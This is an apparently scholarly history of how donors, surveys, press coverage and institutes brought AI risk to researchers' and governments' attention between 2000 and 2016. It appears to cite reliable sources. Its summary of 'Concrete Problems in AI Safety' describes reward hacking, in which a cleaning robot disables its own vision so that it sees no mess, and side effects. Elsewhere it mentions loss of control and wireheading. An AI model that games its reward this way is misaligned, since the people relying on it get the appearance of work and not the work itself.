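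Neither funder set criteria for judging a project a failure. Grantees had to report to the institute once a year, and Open Philanthropy promised to follow their publications and talks. But it warned at the outset that it did not expect to know with confidence how well the projects were succeeding, because the real benefit was the long-term development of the field. That was sensible for a new subject, but it meant that almost any outcome would be compatible with success. The closest thing to an early assessment came in 2016, when Open Philanthropy still considered AI risk neglected.

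### Musk's next project

Musk also acted on his concern by launching OpenAI with Sam Altman on 11 December 2015, about three months after the first grants were due to begin. The two were its co-chairs. Musk, Thiel and other backers pledged $1 billion, a hundred times Musk's gift to the Future of Life Institute, but they paid much less. OpenAI later said Musk had given less than $45 million, which could still be more than four times what he had promised the institute.

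OpenAI hired deep-learning researchers at salaries meant to compete with those of companies and gave them a laboratory to work in, which the competition could not do. Its first research director, Sutskever, had been in Puerto Rico in January and had spoken at the institute's dinner in San Francisco in June. But OpenAI's main business was building AI, which the competition's rules had excluded.

When the institute asked academics to cut their budgets, it suggested that more money might follow. Musk's move made that less likely. The institute still had $4 million of his pledge to spend on whichever areas turned out to be most promising, but Musk did not make a second gift that would have turned the competition into a regular source of funding. Researchers who had accepted smaller grants would have to look elsewhere for more, and by 2016 the most likely source was Open Philanthropy.

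## When AI risk gained attention among researchers, the press, companies and governments

Most of the researchers found through Musk's competition already had some interest in the subject, so some recognition must have come before the large gifts. Opinion surveys, a textbook, newspaper archives and official reports help show when each group began to pay attention. This evidence doesn't depend on donors' memories, as the funders' own accounts do, although patrons helped pay for some of it.

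### Researchers before the large gifts

Computer scientists had views about machines taking control long before anyone funded work on the problem. In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. Of those who answered a question about the risk of intelligent machines taking over human affairs, about half considered it negligible and most of the rest substantial. Müller and Bostrom (2016) revived this half-forgotten poll in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, which reported their own survey.

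Few leading researchers pursued the question in the decades that followed. Russell writes in *Human Compatible* that AI researchers aimed for human-level or superhuman AI but hardly considered what would happen if they succeeded. He and Norvig ended the first edition of their textbook, in 1995, with a section called "What If We Do Succeed?", which raised the possibility of good and bad outcomes but reached no firm conclusion.

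In 2008 Eric Horvitz, then president of the AAAI, convened its panel on the long-term future of AI, with Bart Selman as co-chair. The 25 members listed in AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* included the prominent researchers Tom Mitchell, Sebastian Thrun and Andrew Ng. One group considered the pace and control of AI, another its near-term problems, and a third its ethical and legal issues. The panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had discussed the dangers of genetic engineering in 1975.

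In their August interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) described overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion and about "large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". The first group suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were. But the panel agreed that research on predicting and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable. The profession had examined AI risk but mostly did not recognise it as urgent.

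Some panel members thought there was a sense of urgency among non-experts when they met, and the report mentions the inventor Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and a forthcoming film of it. Outsiders had therefore influenced the profession's agenda by 2009, though a popular author may have had more influence than any donor. Horvitz (2014) traced the long-running One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence to the panel. Several panel members, including Dietterich and Veloso, won grants in the 2015 competition.

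Russell and Norvig discussed AI risk at greater length in the third edition of their textbook, published in December 2009. MIRI's *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI* (2013) counts three and a half pages on the possibility that success in AI might end the human race. The book gave five other risks, including unemployment, only a paragraph or two each. Russell and Norvig discussed the difficulty of stating the right goal for a machine, and Yudkowsky's argument that designers should build in friendliness from the start. In the introduction they wrote that ensuring AI is friendly "is also a concern", a passage quoted in the online post *AGI and Friendly AI in the dominant AI textbook*. Students at the 1,200 or so universities that used the book could now encounter the argument in an ordinary course.

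Russell and Norvig's textbook contains the earliest clear sign of the donors' influence on mainstream teaching. It cites a chapter that Yudkowsky published in 2008, when the Singularity Institute employed him and Thiel was one of its most important donors. But the textbook also drew on Good, Omohundro and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, and Russell had been asking what success in AI would mean since before the institute existed. The early gifts probably affected what the textbook's section on AI risk covered more than whether Russell and Norvig wrote it.

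Russell recalls that in 2010 most people who worried about superhuman AI were still outsiders. By 2013 he was convinced that superhuman AI was possibly the most important question facing humanity. He first presented his argument in public that November, to an audience of mostly retired people at an art gallery in south London.

### The first survey, 2012 to 2013

Müller and Bostrom asked four groups when they expected machines to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. They also asked respondents to assume that such machines would exist at some point and to divide 100 per cent among five outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The table gives the average probabilities for the two worst outcomes.

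| Group | Replies | Response rate | Bad or extremely bad | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 49% | 35% | 18% |
| Participants in two Oxford conferences on general AI | 72 of 111 | 65% | 36% | 24% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 10% | 19% | 6% |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 29% | 21% | 8% |
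| All | 170 of 549 | 31% | 31% | 18% |

The overall figure of 31 per cent is a poor guide to what AI researchers thought, because 42 per cent of the replies came from participants in the general-AI conferences, who had chosen to attend events about building human-level machines or the risks of doing so. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, objected that only the 29 most cited authors were leading experts. That group put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 21 per cent.

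People who thought the subject was silly had less reason to answer Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher known for his criticism of AI, refused and called it biased and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not answered, but only three then replied, too few to correct for the problem. The invitation to the most cited authors also mentioned that Bostrom would use the results in his book, which could have attracted people or put them off, depending on their views.

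In a 2013 survey, some senior researchers put the probability of existential catastrophe from AI at 8 per cent on average. Their answers were anonymous, so they had little public reason to exaggerate. The survey did not include a question about whether the danger deserved research.

### The New York Times, 1986 to 2016

The longest record of press attention comes from *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016). From more than three million New York Times articles published between January 1986 and mid-2016, Fast and Horvitz extracted over 8,000 paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three paid workers rated each paragraph's relevance to AI and its optimism on five-point scales, then marked the hopes and concerns it expressed. One of the concerns was losing control of powerful AI systems, as in the *Terminator*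 films.

Fast and Horvitz counted an article as expressing a concern if just one worker found it in one paragraph. They chose this loose rule after checking the workers' answers on military uses of AI, where a single worker's mark was right 81 per cent of the time. Requiring two marks removed all the errors but missed 41 per cent of the genuine examples. Loss of control was mentioned only 231 times in thirty years, so they could not accept losing that many. If the error rate was the same for loss of control, roughly 40 of the 231 were mistakes.

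The proportion of articles that mentioned AI was lowest in 1995 and rose sharply from late 2009. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one throughout. The share of AI articles that expressed worry about loss of control grew, and in recent years it was more than three times as high as in the 1980s. Because AI articles were also becoming more common, the number expressing this worry must have grown even faster than the share.

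It is harder to say exactly when the worry rose. The 231 mentions average fewer than eight a year, so a few articles could shift the apparent turning point. The New York Times also hardly represents the whole press, though Fast and Horvitz found a similar rise in Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015, using a program trained on the newspaper data.

The clearest early example of the press overstating experts' concern is a 2009 article on the AAAI panel. It described computer scientists as "impressed and alarmed" by advances in AI and debating whether to limit some research. The panel's own report, published within weeks or months of the article, described the scientists as mostly comfortable. Fast and Horvitz could not identify what caused the rise in AI coverage, but noted that it followed a front-page story on the panel and a revival of neural networks. Horvitz had run the panel, so he may have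 been inclined to notice its influence.

### The reception of *Superintelligence*

Public attention to AI risk was already rising in the spring of 2014, before Bostrom's book appeared. That April, the American broadcaster National Public Radio called Russell in Iceland to ask about *Transcendence*, a new Hollywood film about superhuman AI, which he had not seen. The film also gave Russell, Hawking, Tegmark and Wilczek an opportunity that no donor had paid for. Their article in The Independent used the film to introduce the subject, and the headline began with the film's title.

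Bostrom's book came out that summer and reached many readers outside the field, including Musk. It also included a survey of researchers that readers could cite against the charge that only outsiders worried. AI researchers were more divided in their response. Ng, who had sat on the 2008–09 panel, compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about "overpopulation on the planet Mars". Russell replied to him in IEEE Spectrum with *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, arguing that a distant danger may still require work now. He suspected that colleagues who denied the risk were mainly defending their field against a perceived attack.

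In *Intelligence Explosion*, slides whose title matches that of a session at the Puerto Rico conference, Selman recalled that his panel had found the warnings from outside AI too alarmist. Five years later, he saw a change of sentiment among "a good fraction" of researchers. He attributed this to a series of events, chiefly advances in machine perception, as computers were finally beginning to see and hear. Earlier planning and reasoning programs had relied on people to supply a description of the world, but machines could now get one for themselves. His slides do not mention Bostrom's book. He added that researchers had no consensus on what to do.

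The book's effect is better documented for donors than for researchers. Musk publicly recommended it, and Karnofsky said its reception changed his mind about what experts believed. Better technology seems to have influenced Selman's colleagues more than the book did.

### Researchers in 2016

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the first large survey to ask machine-learning researchers directly about safety. In May and June 2016, the team wrote to 1,634 people who had published at two leading conferences the year before, and 352 (21 per cent) replied. The invitation did not mention the subject, so that people with strong views on it would not be the most likely to answer. The Future of Life Institute, the Oxford institute and Open Philanthropy all supported the work, so funders of AI safety helped to pay for measuring its acceptance among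 researchers.

The researchers read an extract from Russell's argument that highly advanced AI might pursue the wrong goals. Seventy per cent said it pointed to a problem that was at least moderately important, including 5 per cent who placed it among the most important in the field. But 63 per cent thought working on it now was less valuable than working on other problems, and only 8 per cent thought it more valuable. Half considered the argument for an intelligence explosion unlikely to be right.

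The researchers were more favourable towards safety research in general. Forty-eight per cent wanted society to give more priority to minimising the risks of AI, and 12 per cent wanted less. That question covered more than Russell's problem, so it is unclear from the result how many wanted more work on loss of control in particular. The median researcher gave "extremely bad" outcomes, such as human extinction, a 5 per cent chance.

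Respondents had spent an average of 8.6 years in the field, compared with 11.1 for a sample of non-respondents, and had fewer citations. Grace and colleagues considered these differences small, but the survey may slightly under-represent senior researchers.

The difference between the 8 per cent that the most cited researchers gave in 2013 and the later 5 per cent does not show that concern had fallen. The 8 per cent is an average, so a few very worried respondents could have raised it above the median, which is the measure used for the 5 per cent. The two surveys also defined human-level AI differently. Nobody asked the same researchers the same questions before and after Musk's gift, so there is no direct measure of how far opinion moved.

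### Companies and governments

Google promised DeepMind an ethics board when it bought the company in January 2014. This is an early sign that a large company took the dangers of AI seriously, but it is hard to interpret because the board could have spent all its time on privacy. According to Silicon Republic's *Google-owned DeepMind will examine AI’s potential impact on society* (2017), the board first met in early 2016, and its members and the subjects they discussed were still secret in October 2017.

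The donors' only connection to DeepMind was as investors. Thiel supplied £1.4 million of the first £2 million it raised, according to *DeepMind and Google*. The ethics board is unlikely to have been his idea, since he told the Singularity Summit in 2009 that he feared the Singularity would take too long to arrive. Other technology leaders were unconvinced for years. Timelines records that Mark Zuckerberg, who founded Facebook with Moskovitz, publicly dismissed AI risk in 2017.

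The attention of the British and American governments is easier to date, because both countries produced official reports on 12 October 2016. The White House published the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) after holding public workshops and asking for comments, according to Inside Privacy's *White House releases report on the future of artificial intelligence*. The council thought general AI was still decades away, according to Conditt (2016), *US Government getting serious about artificial intelligence in newly released report*. It called for long-term investment in AI research and for work on ethics and security, a much wider programme than preventing loss of control.

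In Britain, groups funded by private donors took part in the inquiry that preceded the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016). The committee's *Oral evidence* (2016) lists six written submissions from the witnesses at its hearing on 24 May. One came jointly from the Oxford institute, the Cambridge centre, the Future of Life Institute and the Global Priorities Project, a small policy group from the effective altruism movement. The others came from bodies such as the Royal Society, the research councils and the AAAI.

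Patronage had given these groups the staff to write to Parliament, but they did not control which of their points Parliament took up. Oxford Martin School (2016), whose researchers contributed evidence, listed transparency, bias and accountability among the committee's main concerns. The committee's interim chair, Tania Mathias, said AI had some way to go before it resembled the machines of *Star Wars* (quoted in Wired-Gov, *Government thinking on AI and robotics needs reboot*, 2016). These two reports are good evidence that governments had noticed AI, but much weaker evidence that they had accepted AI risk.

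### Which came first

Giving by the four best-known donors began with Thiel's first matching offer in the winter of 2005–06. Musk's pledge of January 2015 was the first gift of more than $1 million specifically for AI safety research.

| Sign of attention | Date | Distance from Thiel's first gift | Distance from Musk's gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill Joy's warning in Wired magazine | April 2000 | 6 years before | 15 years before |
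| Richard Posner's book *Catastrophe* | November 2004 | 1 year before | 10 years before |
| AAAI panel's interim report | August 2009 | 3½ years after | 5½ years before |
| Textbook's third edition | December 2009 | 4 years after | 5 years before |
| Rise in New York Times coverage of AI | From late 2009 | 4 years after | 5 years before |
| Russell convinced, by his own account | 2013 | 7 years after | 1 to 2 years before |
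| Google's promise of an ethics board | January 2014 | 8 years after | 1 year before |
| Hawking and colleagues' article | April 2014 | 8 years after | 9 months before |
| *Superintelligence* | Summer 2014 | 8½ years after | 6 months before |
| Grace and colleagues' survey | May–June 2016 | 10½ years after | 16 months after |
| British and American government reports | October 2016 | Nearly 11 years after | 21 months after |

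Musk's gift came too late to have caused anything in the first nine rows. When he gave it, the standard textbook had covered AI risk for five years, and a prominent researcher had been convinced of it for at least a year. Open Philanthropy made its largest grants later, in 2016 and 2017.

Thiel's gifts came early enough to have influenced every event in the table after Posner's book, but nearly four years passed before the first of those events. The chapter cited in the textbook provides a specific connection for part of that period. The only link to the AAAI panel is a general sense of public urgency, to which Kurzweil's book also contributed. According to Timelines, MIRI itself later considered that Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, had reached similar worries about general AI independently of Yudkowsky and Bostrom.

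Only the 2016 signs followed a large gift. The competition's winners were due to receive their first payments in September 2015, only eight months before the Commons hearing. Few could have produced much research before the hearing, so if Musk's gift influenced the committee, it probably did so through publicity or by strengthening existing organisations.

Whether recognition or philanthropic funding came first also depends on what counts as recognition. A textbook chapter shows that two authors took the subject seriously, while a survey can show how many researchers did. If recognition means wide acceptance among researchers, the first good evidence of it dates from 2016, after Musk's gift. Researchers may have accepted the risk earlier, but nobody had asked those in machine learning about Russell's argument before then.

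### Why timing alone cannot decide

The order of events cannot show that a gift influenced what came afterwards, though it can rule out the gift as a cause of anything that came before. Between 2009 and 2016, donors gave more, AI improved quickly and famous people began to warn about it, and each of these changes could explain much of the rise in attention.

Deep learning is the best-supported explanation for researchers' growing attention to AI risk. It gave them a reason to expect powerful AI sooner, whether or not they had any contact with donors, and Selman named progress in perception as the main cause of the change he saw. In a survey by Grace and colleagues, about two-thirds of researchers thought progress had been faster in the second half of their careers, which was roughly the previous three years for the median respondent. Technical progress also explains why Google wanted to buy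 DeepMind, but it does not explain why people concluded that AI might escape human control. The same progress could have led them only to worry about jobs or to welcome the technology. Over the same period, both fear about AI's effect on work and hope for its use in healthcare grew in New York Times articles. The specific argument about control came from writers, some of whom received support from patrons.

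Warnings from famous people can explain why the press and the public listened when they did. Hawking and Musk could reach millions of people without a grant, and a 2015 article in Fast and Horvitz's collection cited both as examples of people worried about AI. But these warnings were partly tied to patronage. Tegmark, who wrote the 2014 article with Hawking, was founding the Future of Life Institute with Tallinn that same spring. Musk was also a donor, and his $10 million made headlines because it came from him, so nobody can separate the attention due to the money from the attention due to his fame.

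The three influences also strengthened one another. Better AI made the warnings more believable, the warnings made the subject more respectable among scientists, and Musk cited the scientists' letter as his reason for giving. Removing any one influence might have weakened the other two, so their combined effect can't be divided into separate shares. Yearly figures for 2009 to 2016 would provide only eight data points, and because all three influences rose together, almost any division of the credit would fit them. Separating their effects would require a case in which donors gave heavily while the technology stood still, or in which the technology advanced and nobody gave.

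## What the money paid for: people, meetings and publications

Timing does not distinguish the donors' influence from that of better technology, but it is also possible to trace what the money bought. If gifts led anyone to recognise AI risk, they did so by paying for someone's time, a meeting, a post or a piece of research. The payer was often not one of the four famous donors.

### Two writers

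Yudkowsky's time was the cheapest thing donors paid for, since the Singularity Institute had a very small budget in its early years. In its first decade he wrote *Creating Friendly AI*, the blog posts that persuaded Tallinn, and the 2008 chapter that Russell and Norvig cited. He had no degree, so a university was unlikely to pay him for any of it. He might have written some of it unpaid, as he did his first essay on the Singularity in 1996, but he probably would not have written a post almost every day for two years. Campos and Schiff credit his institute and Bostrom's with most of the early influential articles on AI risk. They note that safety researchers still use terms the two institutes promoted, such as "corrigibility", which means that an AI system lets people correct it or switch it off.

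Like Thiel, Martin supported the posts, though indirectly. His money started the Oxford institute, which sponsored Overcoming Bias, the blog where Yudkowsky published most of them. According to Ough, Bostrom heard that Martin planned to pay for research on the future at Oxford and made his case to the university's development office. Martin gave the university more than £70 million, then the largest gift in its history, and a small portion went to the institute.

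Martin's school also paid for much of the time Bostrom spent writing *Superintelligence*. In 2011 it set up a second programme under him, which ran until the grant ended in 2015, according to the Oxford Martin School's *The Oxford Martin Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology*. *New AI risks research institute at Oxford*, a notice on LessWrong, describes the programme as roughly a spin-off of the older institute, focused on the risks of AI and nanotechnology. The RSA's *Professor Nick Bostrom*, a speaker profile from shortly before the book came out, lists him as director of both and as a professor in the philosophy faculty. The faculty may have paid part of his salary, but there is no sign that Thiel, Tallinn, Musk or Open Philanthropy paid any of it.

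Thiel's and Martin's money reached the book indirectly. Campos and Schiff trace many of its ideas to MIRI and the Oxford institute, and mention more than a decade of mailing-list conversations between Bostrom and members of MIRI. Martin had funded Bostrom, and Thiel had helped to pay some of the people Bostrom was arguing with.

In its submission to REF 2021, the national assessment of British university research, Oxford reported that the book had sold more than 250,000 copies. It also credited the book, together with the institute's other work, with making AI safety a focus of philanthropic funding. Oxford had reason to claim as much as it could, because British universities receive public money according to these assessments. But Musk recommended the book five months before his gift, and Karnofsky has said that its reception changed his mind. Most of the famous donors' money was therefore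 a result of the best-known publication on AI risk, not a cause of it.

### The Singularity Summits

The Singularity Institute's annual conference began at Stanford in 2006, a few months after Thiel's first matching offer, and ran until 2012. It gave the institute's small circle a way to meet scientists, entrepreneurs and investors who would not have joined a mailing list. Tallinn and Tegmark both took part in 2011, three years before they founded the Future of Life Institute with three others. The conference may have helped bring them together, but they could have met without it, since Tallinn was already looking for scientists to take up the cause.

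Large donors paid for less of this than one might expect, since by 2011 attendees were covering the conference's costs. The donors kept the institute going and paid the staff who organised the conference. Not everyone came to hear about danger. Many speakers, including Kurzweil, looked forward to the Singularity, and an audience could easily leave more excited about superhuman AI than worried by it.

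The most consequential meeting was about building AI. In 2010 Hassabis and Shane Legg wanted money for a company that would try to create general AI, a plan most investors would have thought absurd. They went to that year's summit hoping to meet Thiel, and Yudkowsky introduced them. Thiel became the first investor in their company, DeepMind. The summit thus led to a laboratory within months, but that laboratory had no safety team of any size until the end of 2016.

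### Centres, chairs and respectability

The donors paid for staff and for an institution that other academics could join without looking foolish. They did not buy the reputations of Price, Rees and Russell, who held chairs before any patron paid them to work on AI risk. In Cambridge this led to more conventional funding, because Tallinn's seed gift paid staff to apply for larger grants. When the Leverhulme Trust later funded the Centre for the Future of Intelligence there, Price became its academic director. If staff paid from Tallinn's gift worked on the Leverhulme application, the gift helped to bring in about 75 times its own value.

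The new centre's founders wrote on the Future of Life Institute's website that they were building on the agenda of the Puerto Rico conference and on pioneering work by that institute and its Oxford counterpart, and that Musk's grants had "helped massively boost this field". They also hoped to collaborate with the Future of Life Institute, which gave them a reason to be generous with credit. According to the Oxford Martin School's *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence*, the centre was a joint venture of Cambridge, Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley, and Bostrom welcomed the trust's decision to support a "fledgling field". The trust, a general research charity, was now paying four universities to study superintelligence as well as near-term problems such as autonomous weapons. This was possible partly because private donors had already funded groups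 able to receive the money.

A gift can also give one person credibility. Chris Olah, who later did much of the best-known work on what happens inside neural networks, had no degree. He held a Thiel Fellowship, a $100,000 award from the Thiel Foundation that lets young people work on their own projects. In *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad*, he recalled that the money mattered less than the award's effect on the adults in his life, who "totally came around" once he had won it. The fellowship was not for work on AI risk, but Olah later co-authored the paper that did most to bring safety to the attention of machine-learning researchers.

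### From nonprofits to company teams

Much of what the early donors paid for ended up at companies, as researchers left MIRI and the Oxford institute for DeepMind and OpenAI. Jan Leike, for example, moved from Oxford to DeepMind. Farquhar's estimates in *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* imply that by the end of 2016 DeepMind, OpenAI and Google Brain, Google's other AI laboratory, together had the equivalent of four to seven full-time safety researchers, while MIRI had seven research fellows.

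These moves put people who cared about AI risk in daily contact with colleagues who were building AI, though they added nobody to the field. In 2017 Leike and Legg of DeepMind and Christiano and Amodei, by then at OpenAI, co-wrote a paper with others on training AI systems from people's judgements. Christiano had held a grant from Musk's competition and Amodei had advised Open Philanthropy. Google and OpenAI paid the salaries, but earlier donors had supported some of the people and the conversations.

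The nonprofits may also have put people off. Coconote's *Exploring AI Development and Safety* is a transcript of a conversation among the founders of Anthropic, an AI company that former OpenAI staff set up in 2021. One founder remembers wanting to help with AI safety in 2016 and asking advisers how. Some replied that only someone superb at decision theory, one of MIRI's specialities, could contribute, and others that powerful AI was not coming. OpenAI's staff said that an engineer would be useful, and the founder joined. Such a person needed an employer with engineering work, which MIRI and the Oxford institute could not offer.

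### Counting papers

Nobody has produced a reliable count of publications by year and funder for the period up to 2015, though such a count would be the most direct test of what donors' money produced. Riedel and Deibel compiled a database of research on the safety of "transformative AI", but aimed for complete coverage only for 2016 to 2020, partly because organisations often lacked full records of earlier work. The database holds about 360 papers, books and reports from those years by 17 organisations with at least some focus on safety. The best evidence for the earlier years is Farquhar's description of 2014, when the Oxford institute worked mostly on strategy and MIRI on mathematics that had little to do with deep learning.

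Their clearest totals are for technical papers in two later years.

| Year | All technical papers found | From the 17 organisations | From anyone else | The organisations' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 92 | 73 | 19 | 79% |
| 2020 | 82 | 50 | 32 | 61% |

These shares don't measure how much of the work patrons paid for, because the 17 organisations include DeepMind, which belonged to Google, and OpenAI, which had both donors and investors. Riedel and Deibel name the Berkeley centre, the Oxford institute, DeepMind and OpenAI among the largest contributors of technical papers. The first two were university groups funded largely by private gifts, and the others were AI developers. MIRI, which had the longest list of donors, is not one of the four, though by 2020 it was keeping most of its research unpublished.

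The shares are also too high, because Riedel and Deibel asked the organisations for their papers and had no equally good way to find anyone else's. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, pointed out in the comments that they had listed a paper Dan Hendrycks wrote with DeepMind staff but missed one he wrote the same year without a DeepMind co-author, which had four times the citations. Steinhardt disclosed that he had worked with some of the students he thought they had overlooked.

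In the argument that followed, Riedel was reluctant to count Hendrycks's papers because someone would probably have written them even if nobody worried about transformative AI. Steinhardt agreed that similar work would probably have appeared within three years, but thought this test too strict, since most of the listed papers from DeepMind and the Berkeley centre would also fail it. If he is right, the wider field would soon have done much of the funded groups' published research anyway, and the donors' money got that research published earlier and by authors who connected it to AI risk.

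### *Concrete Problems* as a test case

The best single paper on which to try these distinctions appeared in June 2016. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, set out five ways in which a machine-learning system can cause an accident, and illustrated them with an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

- It may knock over a vase because that is the quickest way to the mess (side effects).
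- If it earns its reward by seeing no mess, it may disable its own vision (reward hacking).
- Its owners cannot check every decision, so it must learn from a few checks that a stray sweet wrapper is rubbish and a stray phone is not (scalable oversight).
- It should try out new ways of mopping, but not a wet mop in an electrical socket (safe exploration).
- What it learned in offices may be dangerous in a factory (distributional shift).

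*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had six authors, three at Google Brain and one each at OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, so Google paid for more of the paper than any donor did. The only philanthropic grant they acknowledge is Christiano's, from Musk's competition. The Future of Life Institute's *Counterfactual Human Oversight* lists it as $50,000 to study systems that act as a human operator would have acted if asked. Riedel and Deibel's rules count funders as well as employers but leave Google Brain off the list of safety organisations. They would therefore split the credit equally between OpenAI and the Future of Life Institute, which would greatly exaggerate what Musk's gift paid for.

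The authors' personal ties to donors were much closer than their financial ones. Karnofsky (2016), in a post also titled *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, described four of the six as friends and technical advisers of Open Philanthropy, though many accounts mention only two. Amodei was already its scientific adviser when he worked at Baidu, the Chinese technology company. Open Philanthropy had consulted him, Olah and Steinhardt about machine learning, including which goals industry and other funders neglected. The authors thank Karnofsky, Beckstead and Dewey of Open Philanthropy for discussions, along with Norvig, Legg, Sutskever and Jeff Dean, one of Google's most senior engineers.

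The nonprofits' ideas are easiest to find in two of the five problems, side effects and reward hacking. Amodei and colleagues wrote that these had a much smaller literature than safe exploration and distributional shift. On side effects, they built on informal work about "low impact agents" by Stuart Armstrong of the Oxford institute. They called reward hacking a generalisation of "wireheading", an older term for a system taking control of its own reward signal, a problem MIRI had studied. Without the two institutes, a list of accident problems would probably have looked more like ordinary engineering.

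"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" distanced itself from the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It listed both under "Futurist Community" and noted that neither had focused much on modern machine learning. It argued that accidents could be discussed without invoking superintelligence, and that extreme scenarios could lead to imprecise speculation. A reader could therefore accept all five of the problems it described and still think AI risk far-fetched.

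The paper was partly tactical. In the founders' conversation, one speaker, evidently Amodei, recalls deciding with Olah to tie AI safety, usually discussed in abstract terms, to the machine learning of the day. Another describes the paper as "almost like kind of political project". The aim was to collect problems that researchers already found reasonable, recruit credible authors from several institutions and talk to about 20 people at Google Brain to build support for publishing. That speaker now thinks the problems were not really the right ones, but still values the paper as an exercise in building consensus. The founders had an interest in presenting themselves as early and right, although this admission does not serve that interest.

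Donors promoted "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" at once. Karnofsky recommended it in the week it appeared, as a guide to the research his organisation would be most excited to fund. The Future of Life Institute (2016) interviewed Amodei about it that August, after he had moved to OpenAI, and its interviewer argued against leaving a foreseeable problem until later. Philanthropy had contributed one small grant, some of the paper's ideas and many of the connections among its authors. The paper persuaded other researchers mostly because it came from Google and OpenAI, and a foundation could not have bought that directly.

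### Did the gifts help to start a race?

Some critics think the donors made the danger worse. They argue that people who feared superhuman AI introduced its builders to one another, financed them and then financed their competitors. Their best evidence is DeepMind's history. Its founders met Thiel through the institute that warned about such machines, Google bought the company, and Musk started OpenAI partly because he feared Google's lead.

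In their conversation, the founders recall that OpenAI's work on scaling (making models more capable by training larger ones on more data) began in a safety team that Amodei had started. The team wanted to forecast progress so that people would take safety seriously. It also wanted language models good enough to learn from human feedback, which one founder calls "the whole reason for scaling these models up". This work resulted in GPT-3, the 2020 model that led much of the industry to build larger ones. Open Philanthropy's $30 million covered three of those years. If the founders remember correctly, concern for safety sped up the development of AI, and the people who did the work intended to make models more capable.

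There is good evidence that the donors were not mostly responsible for the race to build AI. Google started Google Brain in 2011 without any of them, and the 2012 result that set off the boom in deep learning came from a university group in Toronto. Thiel was not the only person willing to back DeepMind, since other investors put up £600,000 of its first £2 million, though nobody else is known to have offered as much as he did. In 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, more than 30 times Open Philanthropy's grant. By then companies had commercial reasons, unrelated to philanthropy, to build larger models. The donors probably had more influence on who was racing, and on how early someone openly tried to build general AI, than on whether companies would compete.

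In May 2015, before Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI any money, its staff asked Christiano about the risk that its grants would speed up AI. He said that faster progress might leave society less prepared for advanced AI, but that other considerations offset this, such as AI's possible use against other threats to human survival. He was highly uncertain about the overall effect. He still expected that a funder worried about safety would probably reduce the risk by entering the field, even if some of its grants sped AI up, because it might push other researchers towards safety. Christiano later worked at OpenAI, so he was not a neutral judge, but two of his predictions can be compared with what happened. AI work did speed up, and DeepMind and OpenAI became two of the largest publishers of technical safety research. Paper counts cannot show whether that research reduced the risk by more than the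 faster progress added to it.

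## What other fields, and the decades without patrons, suggest

Funding, technical progress and famous warnings all increased while AI risk was gaining attention, so we cannot separate their effects by studying AI risk alone. Other fields can help, because some had donors but no technical progress and others grew with little help from large donors. Sociologists took up the general question in the 1970s, while trying to explain the protest movements of the 1960s.

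### Grievances, money and movements

Most American sociologists had explained social movements by their members' grievances. McCarthy and Zald (1977), in *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements*, doubted this because several studies had found little connection between how deprived people were and whether they protested. They were willing to assume that every society has enough discontent to supply a movement, provided the movement is well organised and has the resources of some elite group. They took this assumption from the sociologists Ralph Turner and Lewis Killian, who considered it extreme. McCarthy and Zald's theory, called resource mobilisation, holds that money, labour and organisation largely determine which grievances turn into movements. For example, older Americans needed help with medical costs, but a lobbying group set up by trade unions organised them only after the bill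 for Medicare, their public health insurance, was before Congress.

Some of McCarthy and Zald's terms suit AI risk well. They called people who give a cause money or time without standing to benefit directly "conscience constituents". Organisations that appeal mainly to such people, which they called professional, tend to use few of them as workers. MIRI is a fair example, since it had thousands of donors but a small paid staff did the research. McCarthy and Zald also allowed for supporters who do not share a movement's values, which comes close to describing Thiel. Tallinn fits the term "conscience constituent" less well, because someone who thinks AI may kill everyone has a direct interest in preventing it.

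McCarthy and Zald's first hypothesis was that movements receive more money as people have more wealth to spare. PayPal, Skype, Facebook and cryptocurrency created such wealth. But McCarthy and Zald noted that the hypothesis does not predict which movements will benefit, and most of Thiel's philanthropy went to causes other than AI risk. They also defined a movement as a set of opinions, which can exist without any organisation, while their hypotheses mostly concern the growth of organisations. The theory is better at explaining why there were AI risk institutes than why a computer scientist came to agree with them.

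Other sociologists thought McCarthy and Zald gave outside money too much credit. Jenkins (1983), in *Resource mobilization theory and the study of social movements*, argued that how well a group is already organised matters most. Doug McAdam, in his history of black protest, argued that excluded groups often have to force unwilling elites to act, and that elite involvement may kill a movement (summarised in Oliver, 2014, *Reading and Lecture notes for social movements classes*).

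### Civil rights: money that followed protest

In *Channeling Black Insurgency* (1986), J. Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert tested these views on the American civil rights movement. They compared private foundations' grants to black organisations from 1953 to 1980, year by year, with counts of protests from newspaper reports, and distinguished organisations built by ordinary black Americans from those run by professional staff. The grants mostly came after the protests and went mainly to moderate, professional organisations. Jenkins and Eckert concluded that foundations did not start the movement but channelled it towards lawsuits, lobbying and other conventional work.

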